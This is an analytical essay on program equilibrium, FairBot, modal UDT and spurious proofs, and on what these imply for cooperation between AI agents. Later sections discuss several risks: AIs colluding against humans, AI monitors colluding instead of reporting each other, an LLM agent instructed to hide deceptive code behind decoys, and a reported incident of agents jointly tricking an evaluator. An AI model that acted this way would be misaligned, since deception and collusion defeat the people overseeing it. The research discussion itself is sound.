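Suppose a causal decision theorist expects to face FairBot. Submitting DefectBot would earn 1 point and submitting FairBot would earn 2. The opponent reads the program only after the theorist has submitted it, so the choice of program causes the opponent's response. The theorist therefore submits FairBot for ordinary causal reasons.

The same goes for a version of Newcomb's problem in which you write a program to choose for you, and the predictor reads it before filling the boxes. A LessWrong reader asked a few people who would take both boxes in the original problem about this version, and they said they would write a program that takes only one box.

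The FairBot theorem doesn't favour any rival of causal decision theory for choosing which program to submit. The theories disagree about how the program should reason once it is running. A program that reasons causally treats the opponent's action as fixed, so it defects against everyone, like DefectBot. A causal decision theorist would therefore not submit a program that reasons causally, which is awkward for the theory but not a contradiction.

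Decision theories also disagree about predictions made before the agent could choose its program. If a predictor read your code yesterday, rewriting yourself today can't cause it to have put more money in the box. The source-code swap avoids this case because the players choose their programs first. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) distinguish two ideas they consider promising: choosing a whole policy instead of a single action, and reasoning about logical counterfactuals. The source-code swap already makes the players choose policies, so success in this game is not evidence that anyone has solved the problem of logical counterfactuals.

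### FairBot never weighs its options

FairBot's code doesn't mention the payoffs. Two FairBots would still cooperate if mutual cooperation scored 0 points and mutual defection scored 1. PrudentBot has the same limitation. Masquerade compares scores, but only those of its two masks. The person who chose the program looked at the payoff table and decided that mutual cooperation was worth aiming for.

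This objection seems right, and LaVictoire more or less anticipated it. The announcement lists an actual implementation of a decision theory, such as updateless decision theory, as something still to hope for in the source-code swap.

### Games with more than one good outcome

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the fairly obvious goal for two FairBots. But many games have several outcomes that both players would accept. Suppose two players can each choose plan A, plan B or neither. If both choose A, the first player gets 3 points and the second gets 2. If both choose B, the first gets 2 and the second gets 3. In all other cases, each gets 1.

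A natural extension of FairBot first looks for a proof that the opponent will choose the player's favourite plan, and chooses that plan if it finds one. Otherwise it looks for a proof that the opponent will choose the other plan and goes along with that. If it finds neither proof, it chooses neither plan. The chain of worlds gives the outcome:

| World | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
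| 0 | A | B |
| 1 | B | A |
| 2 | neither | neither |
| 3 | neither | neither |

Each player gets 1 point, although either plan would have given each at least 2. If both programs looked for proofs about plan A first, they would choose A at every world. But their programmers would have to agree on this beforehand, which is the kind of coordination FairBot was supposed to make unnecessary. The same failure occurs if the players like both plans equally but check them in different orders.

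Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that the natural analogues of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining game, but they don't show how to resolve it. Larger groups add the problem of coalitions. In their example, three agents have to divide a prize and lose it unless a majority agrees on the split. A participant in the discussion of Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) had already remarked that Löbian cooperation works only because it favours one outcome in advance, and that for games in which the players have different payoffs, "we have no foothold at all".

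### Choosing by proof

Slepnev's post describes an agent that does compare its options. The post builds on Slepnev's work with Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong member, and formalises a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai had proposed. It models the situation as a program, called the universe, which runs the agent and returns a payoff. The agent has access to the universe's source code and its own. For each action *a*, it searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take action *a*, I get payoff *u*". It then takes the action with the highest proven payoff.

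In Newcomb's problem, the universe runs the agent once to predict its choice and again to let it choose. PA can prove from the universe's code alone that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000, so the agent takes one box. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the agent can prove that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, so it cooperates. Nobody has to tell the agent where its copies are, because any program that PA can prove equivalent to the agent counts as a copy.

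### Spurious proofs

A false premise implies anything, so if PA can prove that an agent won't take some action, it can also prove that the action would lead to any given payoff. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) illustrates the danger with a universe where one action yields 5 and another yields 10, like the $5 and $10 notes in the 5-and-10 problem.

Suppose the agent goes through the possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. For the $5 note it starts with 5, and for the $10 note it starts with 0. PA can prove that the agent searches in this order.

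1. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the $5.
2. PA then proves that the agent doesn't take the $10. It follows that PA also proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0".
3. The agent finds this proof before it looks for the correct payoff of 10. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5.
4. So if PA proves that the agent takes the $5, the agent takes it. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that it does.

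The agent takes the $5, and everything it has proved is true, but "If the agent takes the $10, it gets 0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. A proof of such a statement is called spurious. Löb's theorem, which makes two FairBots cooperate, here leads a single agent to a bad choice that nobody intended.

Spurious proofs can also arise in agents whose design looks reasonable. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, considers an agent that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs. If the universe performs a long calculation before paying out the 10, the genuine proof about that action gets longer. The spurious proof doesn't have to include the calculation, so it stays short and the agent may find it first.

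Nesov's solution was to have the agent "play chicken with the universe". Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether PA proves that it won't take some action, and if so, it takes that action. PA would then have proved something false, so if PA is sound, no such proof exists. The argument above fails at the third step, because an agent that found a proof that it won't take the $10 would take the $10 instead of comparing payoffs. The agent also can't prove two different payoffs for the same action, since PA would then prove that it doesn't take the action.

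Benson-Tilsen thought this solution unsatisfactory, because the agent deliberately prevents itself from predicting its own choices. It is also unclear whether an agent able to rewrite its own code would keep the rule, or how to adapt the rule to an agent that reasons with probabilities, which might have to calculate what follows from an action it gives probability 0. But Benson-Tilsen also proved that agents of this type have little alternative. They are guaranteed the best payoff only if the first payoff they check for each action is at least as high as any possible in their universe, and this has much the same effect as playing chicken.

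Another idea was to recognise spurious statements by the lengths of their proofs. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a small universe that poses a problem for this approach. Action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

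If PA proved that action 1 pays 10, the agent would take action 1, and PA could verify this. PA would then prove that the agent gets 10, and hence that PA is consistent, which it can do only if it is inconsistent. So PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, PA is inconsistent and the agent gets 0. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. Yet PA is consistent, so it seems clear that action 1 would have paid 10. Playing chicken doesn't help, because PA never proves that the agent will reject action 1.

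### Modal UDT

Slepnev later proposed restating this kind of agent in provability logic, as *A primer on provability logic* mentions. The result, modal UDT, checks the best outcomes first:

```
ModalUDT:
    for each outcome, from best to worst:
        for each action:
            if PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome"
                then take this action
    take a default action
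```

Every statement about the universe is inside a box, so the fixed-point theorem guarantees that the agent's action is well defined, as it does for modal agents. Checking the best outcomes first also makes many spurious proofs harmless. If the agent finds a spurious proof that some action leads to the best outcome, it takes that action and, since PA is sound, gets that outcome. In the 5-and-10 problem, it proves that taking the $10 pays 10 before it considers any smaller payoff.

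The main theorem about modal UDT applies to provably extensional problems, in which the outcome provably depends only on the agent's action. The original version, summarised in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, states that for each such problem, adding some true axiom to PA lets modal UDT get the best outcome available. The simplest such axiom just lists what each action leads to, so this version isn't very surprising. The later version, which compares modal UDT with a particular rival, is more informative because an axiom from the tower of consistency statements is enough.

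In the universe where action 1 yields 10 if and only if PA is consistent, modal UDT takes action 2 if it searches for proofs in PA. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it proves that action 1 yields 10. A modal UDT that searches in PA+1 therefore takes action 1 and gets the 10.

### Modal UDT against FairBot

Unlike FairBot, modal UDT weighs payoffs, so one might hope that it would also cooperate with FairBot. The theorem doesn't cover this match because playing FairBot isn't an extensional problem, but the chain of worlds still determines the outcome. Suppose modal UDT considers cooperating before defecting, and defects by default.

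| World | What modal UDT finds a proof of | Modal UDT | FairBot | Modal UDT's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperating pays 3 | C | C | 2 |
| 1 | defecting pays 3 | D | C | 3 |
| 2 | defecting pays 3 | D | D | 1 |
| 3 | cooperating pays 2 | C | D | 0 |
| 4 | nothing | D | D | 1 |
| 5 | nothing | D | D | 1 |

Modal UDT and FairBot both defect and get 1 point each, whereas a second FairBot in modal UDT's place would have got 2. To cooperate for the right reason, modal UDT needs a proof that cooperating gets it 2 points. But it acts on such a proof only after failing to find a proof that it can get 3, and PA can't prove that such a search fails. So PA can't infer from "modal UDT cooperates" that "PA proves that modal UDT cooperates", which is what FairBot requires. Using PA+n for modal UDT's searches only delays the same sequence by n worlds.

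If modal UDT considers defection before cooperation, the result is even worse. It proves that cooperating yields 0 but can prove nothing about what defecting yields. It cooperates because that is the only action it can prove anything about, and FairBot defects.

Two identical copies of modal UDT cooperate. But if one considers cooperation first and the other considers defection first, neither finds a proof it can use, and both defect by default. FairBot cooperates with a much wider range of programs because its programmer has already decided which outcome to aim for.

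## What the results were taken to show about real AI agents

People have used results like FairBot's to support three predictions about advanced AI systems: that they could cooperate in one-off encounters by inspecting each other, that they will do so, and that they will leave humans out. Critch and colleagues make only the first prediction, which is the weakest. They observe that one software system can increasingly read another's source code, much as one company can read another's bylaws. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld calls program games "quite a literal direct model" of how AI systems might deal with each other, and gives the example of a charity that publishes the code of the AI system that manages its donations.

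The FairBot theorems support the claim that AI systems could cooperate this way, because they show that two programs written separately can cooperate without either risking exploitation. Whether real systems will do so depends on many conditions that the theorems assume.

### Twenty superintelligences and humanity

Yudkowsky goes much further in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In one item, he imagines twenty superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any person) that have different goals and share the world with humanity. He thinks the natural equilibrium is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity", partly because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. Elsewhere he has suggested that the AIs might form such a coalition through "logical handshakes", or by jointly building a system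 they all trust.

The claim that AIs will cooperate, rather than that they could, assumes that they follow suitable rules. Two CUPODs can read each other's code perfectly and still defect. Twenty AIs with different goals would also have to agree on how to divide their gains, and the natural extensions of FairBot handle such bargaining badly. A superintelligence would have a strong motive to solve these problems and might well do so. But then the prediction depends mostly on how intelligent the AIs are and how much they stand to gain, and only a little on FairBot.

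*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* tries to supply one of the missing steps. It argues that aligning a mind with a given set of values is possible in principle, so superintelligences would probably manage it for themselves and could write down their own values formally to show each other. A formal statement of values is easier to reason about than a huge neural network, but the other AIs would still need evidence that the AI presenting it acts on those values.

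The same post has an argument that doesn't require proofs. The police question three suspects separately, before they can agree on an alibi. Two of them know each other well enough to guess what the other will say, so their stories match. The third suspect's story differs and looks like a lie, although the other two meant no harm. AIs that can predict each other but can't predict every human might leave people out in much the same way.

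Modal agents give some support to this worry. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will, and nobody can prove much about a person. Someone who can't read an AI's code can't make their cooperation depend on what the code says. If they cooperate regardless, PrudentBot exploits them by defecting, and if they defect, it defects too.

But people may not need to understand an AI's code to check a proof about it. A fairly small program can check a proof line by line, whoever wrote it. Duclaux and colleagues relied on this when AI agents wrote most of their Lean code. Lean checked the theorems, so they only had to make sure that the definitions and statements meant what they intended. With a superintelligence, getting these right would be the hard part. Unlike C and D in a game, "cooperates with humanity" is very hard to define precisely enough for a proof of it to be reassuring.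 People would also have to make their own cooperation checkable, perhaps by handing some decisions to a program.

Some people hope that many AIs with different goals would keep each other in check, like the branches of a government. Yudkowsky answers that the AIs could have a balance of power among themselves that doesn't include us. One could object that prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon and deal with each other far more often than with any one client, yet the legal system mostly works. Close ties among insiders therefore needn't harm outsiders, but the comparison is less comforting about superintelligences, because lawyers answer to courts and governments that are more powerful than they are.

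### The 2013 dispute over a "toy problem"

MIRI's critics and supporters were already arguing about the value of modal agents in 2013. In a LessWrong post, *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*, Muehlhauser suggested that theoretical progress is easy in neglected areas, such as those that offer no immediate profit or matter only to people with unusual views. Muehlhauser thought this explained most of MIRI's results, but was puzzled by decision theory. Participants in the September workshop had made plenty of easy progress there, although many researchers had worked on the subject and could build reputations in it.

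Jacob Steinhardt, whom MIRI had listed for the April workshop, replied that modal agents were a bad example. Steinhardt argued that MIRI was studying "a form of decision theory that MIRI itself invented", and that new theorems came easily because nobody else worked on it. Steinhardt compared this to a high-school pastime of inventing mathematical objects and then studying their properties. Steinhardt found it interesting to formalise decision theory in terms of code, but didn't think the easy results showed that other researchers had been inefficient.

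Paul Christiano, who had helped write the robust cooperation paper, partly agreed. He called modal agents "a toy problem where you should expect progress to be fast". He thought the work would look fairly normal as theoretical computer science if it ended in a nice theorem, apart from its unfashionable use of logic. But he defended the wider questions, arguing that nobody had a formal account of how an agent can reason that its decisions are good because its beliefs are accurate, though people evidently do something like this. He also thought there was a reasonable case for the work on updateless decision theory, though he called the problem "very idiosyncratic".

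Steinhardt was right that modal agents were MIRI's own invention, but the source-code swap wasn't. McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz had all studied it earlier, and Muehlhauser's post lists program equilibrium among the recent advances that others could have used. The field is also less isolated now. For example, a UK AI Security Institute funding programme supported the work by Duclaux and colleagues. But wider interest doesn't show that this is more than a toy problem.

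The two sides also disagreed about whether logical obstacles matter in practice. Steinhardt pointed out that people predict their own behaviour without trouble from Löb's theorem, and that computer scientists routinely prove facts about programs even though no algorithm can do this for every program. Someone who worked on program analysis objected that these limits come up all the time, and that researchers avoid them by working only with programs and languages where they can't arise.

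This seems to help Steinhardt's case as much as hurt it, because an AI can also choose to write code that is easy to analyse. In Steinhardt's example, a program sorts the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and lists every possible move between them. Checking a new version of the program then only requires reasoning about a finite machine, which an algorithm can always do.

A participant in the April workshop answered with a thought experiment. Suppose a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to itself. Ordinary careful reasoning could not make it confident enough in each change, so it would need formal proofs. (If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a billion changes would produce about a thousand mistakes.)

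That argument is much stronger for self-improvement than for the prisoner's dilemma. A player in a single round makes one judgement about one opponent, and a small chance of error may be acceptable. Agents like FairBot cooperate only with programs they can analyse, which also gives designers a reason to follow Steinhardt's advice.

### Disclosing code and running it

FairBot can work in practice only if its opponent discloses its code truthfully, the opponent runs the code it disclosed, and FairBot can prove something about how that code behaves. Critch and colleagues assume the first two conditions when they stipulate that each institution can fully see the other's "true operating procedures".

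Some designers have good reasons not to disclose anything. Oesterheld points out that trading firms keep their bots secret because in trading, one side's gain is usually the other's loss. Auctioneers often publish the algorithm that picks the winner, but the disclosure is one-way. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, both players can gain from mutual openness, since a FairBot that can't read its opponent's code will defect.

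Disclosing a program does not help sustain cooperation if the player can secretly run a different one. Suppose two programs cooperate, but Column can replace its program with one that defects but looks the same to Row's program. Row's program still cooperates, and Column gets 3 points instead of 2, so mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. If both players can always change what their program does without changing what the opponent observes, equilibria without randomisation produce only the outcomes they produce in the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. This can hold even when a player observes quite a lot. For example, if Row can only test Column's program on a fixed set of inputs, Column can submit a program that behaves well on those inputs and differently on all others. Testing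 deters this only if the program can't distinguish the tests from the real game, and a familiar worry about AI systems is that they may recognise when someone is evaluating them.

The source-code swap avoids this problem by assumption, because whoever runs the game also runs the submitted programs. Two companies with their own data centres would need some other assurance that each was running the program it had disclosed, and the theorems about modal agents don't provide one.

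Even with honest disclosure, it is hard to prove anything about a large neural network. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that one network can't easily use another's code, because the code that matters is a list of perhaps billions of numbers, and very different lists can produce nearly the same behaviour. A network that took all of its opponent's numbers as input would also have to be larger, which would make it harder for the opponent to read in turn.

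### Confident belief in place of proof

Oesterheld likes the proof-based approach but asked Filan which programs one can really prove things about. Filan answered that the theory is meant to model players with good beliefs about each other, whether or not those beliefs amount to proofs. One then hopes that something like Löb's theorem still holds, "which it may or may not". Oesterheld agreed and called this reading more metaphorical.

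Suppose two agents each cooperate if they are at least 95 per cent confident that the other will. If both expect cooperation, they both cooperate, and if both expect defection, they both defect, so either expectation would be correct. The rule doesn't determine which outcome they will expect. FairBot seemed to have the same two possibilities until Löb's theorem excluded mutual defection. Axioms don't determine how confident an agent is, so these agents need some other reason to expect cooperation, such as experience with similar agents.

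Agents that are uncertain which program they face also lose FairBot's guarantee against exploitation, because a confident belief can be wrong. Duclaux and colleagues define a version of DUPOC that is given only the probability of each possible opponent. It proves which of these opponents would cooperate with it, adds up their probabilities, and cooperates if the total is high enough. Even though its proofs are correct, it can still cooperate with an opponent that defects.

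This may be good enough for many purposes. In the game used here, compared with mutual defection, a player loses 1 point by cooperating with a defector and gains 1 point from mutual cooperation. If a player's caution makes others cooperate, the player can tolerate being wrong now and then. But the player then needs an argument about actual beliefs and can't just appeal to the FairBot theorem.

### Institutions bound by public rules

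Human institutions already make some decisions by public rules. Oesterheld describes the US and German governments as players that can read each other's laws and constitutions. In principle, each government could also study the social media profiles of the other's employees. A policy such as "we don't negotiate with terrorists" is a bit like a line of source code, because it specifies in advance how the government will respond. Oesterheld takes this as some evidence that AI systems could become similarly open to each other.

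Critch and colleagues chose institutions as their main example, and they hope someone can restate their results in a form that is easier to apply to institutions. The analogy works best for rules that leave little room for judgement. Most laws need interpretation, officials sometimes ignore them, and a new government can repeal them. A foreign government that relies on a published policy is trusting courts, habits and reputations as well as the text.

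That makes institutions a good example of conditional cooperation without proofs. They are much weaker evidence for Löbian cooperation, since governments don't decide to cooperate by deriving each other's decisions from their constitutions. Oesterheld also notes that the analogy hasn't led many people to study program equilibrium. Computer scientists find it natural to treat a constitution as an algorithm, but Oesterheld suspects that others may like the comparison less.

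### Language models that write the programs

Language models can inspect a program in a different way, by reading its code and predicting what it will do without proving anything. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner tested this on 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates.

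OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88 per cent correct after the researchers removed the comments and informative class names. When they replaced nearly all names in the code with meaningless strings, it still got 84 per cent right, so it wasn't just recognising labels such as "tit for tat". The models did worse on programs that use random numbers. The models were from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher, but even a few errors in a hundred would rule out a guarantee like FairBot's.

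The researchers then had pairs of agents, all based on the model Kimi K2, write Python programs to play against each other. Each program received its opponent's code as input. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and between matches the agents could study the opponent's last program and write a new one. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively and without deception, and some to use deception where it helped.

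The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more, but didn't score much better than them. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and came to resemble tit-for-tat.

The experiment can show only a limited amount about program equilibrium, because tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation over ten rounds without reading any code. The programs that did inspect code parsed it or searched it for patterns, and none used Löbian reasoning. The researchers didn't use formal verification either.

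One deceptive agent shows both the danger of relying on readable code and how clumsy these attempts were. It was playing the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and can cost each other points by taking the wrong colour. The agent planned to predict its opponent's next move exactly and hide this behind a decoy function, innocent names and a misleading comment. But its final program contains neither the decoy nor the comment, and a careful reader can see the prediction in the code. (The instructions for writing the program forbade comments.)

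In another test, the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, which is a looser version of CliqueBot's rule. Two copies of the model wrote their programs separately, and the programs then played 20 rounds. Over ten such matches, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves. After a round in which both cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

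The high cooperation figures look like a big improvement on separately written CliqueBots, which would almost certainly have defected throughout, but they don't show that the programs recognised each other as similar. The instructions also suggested starting cooperatively and falling back on tit-for-tat if the code analysis was inconclusive, and two tit-for-tat programs cooperate in every round.

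The researchers also simulated populations in which the types of agent with above-average scores became more common. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

Lin and colleagues used o4-mini differently. Two agents took turns rewriting their programs. At each turn, the model read the other agent's current program, wrote a program in response, and revised it using error messages and scores from trial games. The resulting program didn't read its opponent's code, which the model had already read while writing the program.

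The researchers tested this on three small games in which both players always receive the same payoff. In one, the best pair of actions gives each player 11 points, but if only one chooses the right action, both can lose 30. The agents quickly found the best outcome in all three games. They did less well on a task in which two agents move around a grid and must pick up food together. Some runs came close to the best score the researchers had seen, but the average was unstable and fell in later stages. The researchers kept the programs from the best step, the sixteenth.

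Lin and colleagues explain FairBot and Löb's theorem as background, but their agents don't use either. The agents had the same interests, so they had no reason to defect or to lie about their code. Lin and colleagues use this to justify full disclosure in cooperative tasks. Neither they nor Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested language models on the single-round prisoner's dilemma, the problem FairBot solves.

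### How much the players need to know

Duclaux and colleagues studied the single-round game using eight simple programs instead of language models. Four were CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC and CUPOD. The other four simulate how their opponent treats simple programs, and three of them came from the 2013 LessWrong tournament. The researchers worked out what each program does against every other and then looked for equilibria.

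When the programs could read each other's code, both full cooperation and full defection were possible in equilibrium. In every equilibrium with full cooperation, each player chose DUPOC with a probability of at least one ninth. The researchers also simulated populations in which successful programs spread, and every population they tried ended up cooperating fully.

The programs then received only partial information. A transparency of 0 means a program is told nothing about which opponent it faces, and 1 means it is told exactly which one. Each program also has a caution level. At a caution of 0.8, for example, it cooperates only if there is at least an 80 per cent chance that its opponent is one it would cooperate with under full information.

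Cooperation appeared quite suddenly as transparency increased. With a caution of 0.8 and signals based on the programs' behavior, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 led to mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, or 0.07 if the signals were based on similarities in the code. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only under full transparency.

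The exact thresholds shouldn't be taken too seriously, because they depend on the eight programs, and two of the matches depend on the unsolved question of how long it takes to prove that a search will fail. The researchers assumed that such proofs don't fit within the programs' limits. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

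Of the three experiments, only this one included Löbian agents, and the researchers proved what DUPOC would do instead of running it. So far, no language model in these experiments has cooperated by Löbian reasoning, and the Löbian programs have cooperated only in proofs.

Duclaux and colleagues are interested in transparency because cooperation between AIs can be harmful. Some safety methods use one AI to check another's work or argue against it. If each AI could gain by reporting the other, but both would rather that neither reports than that both do, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation then means colluding against the people who rely on them. The experiment suggests that designers could make collusion harder by limiting what the AIs can learn about each other.

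That could conflict with other safety work. Duclaux and colleagues expect tools for understanding how neural networks work internally to help AI agents reason about each other's behaviour. Researchers develop such tools largely so that people can check what an AI is doing, but a tool that makes a model easier for people to read may also make it easier for other models to read.

Duclaux and colleagues give a real example of AIs working together, a 2026 incident reported by OpenAI and the evaluation group METR. AI agents collaborated to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for the others. Duclaux and colleagues find this puzzling because it looks irrational for the individual agent. But if the agents all wanted the same result, they weren't in a prisoner's dilemma and would not have needed to prove anything about each other before helping.
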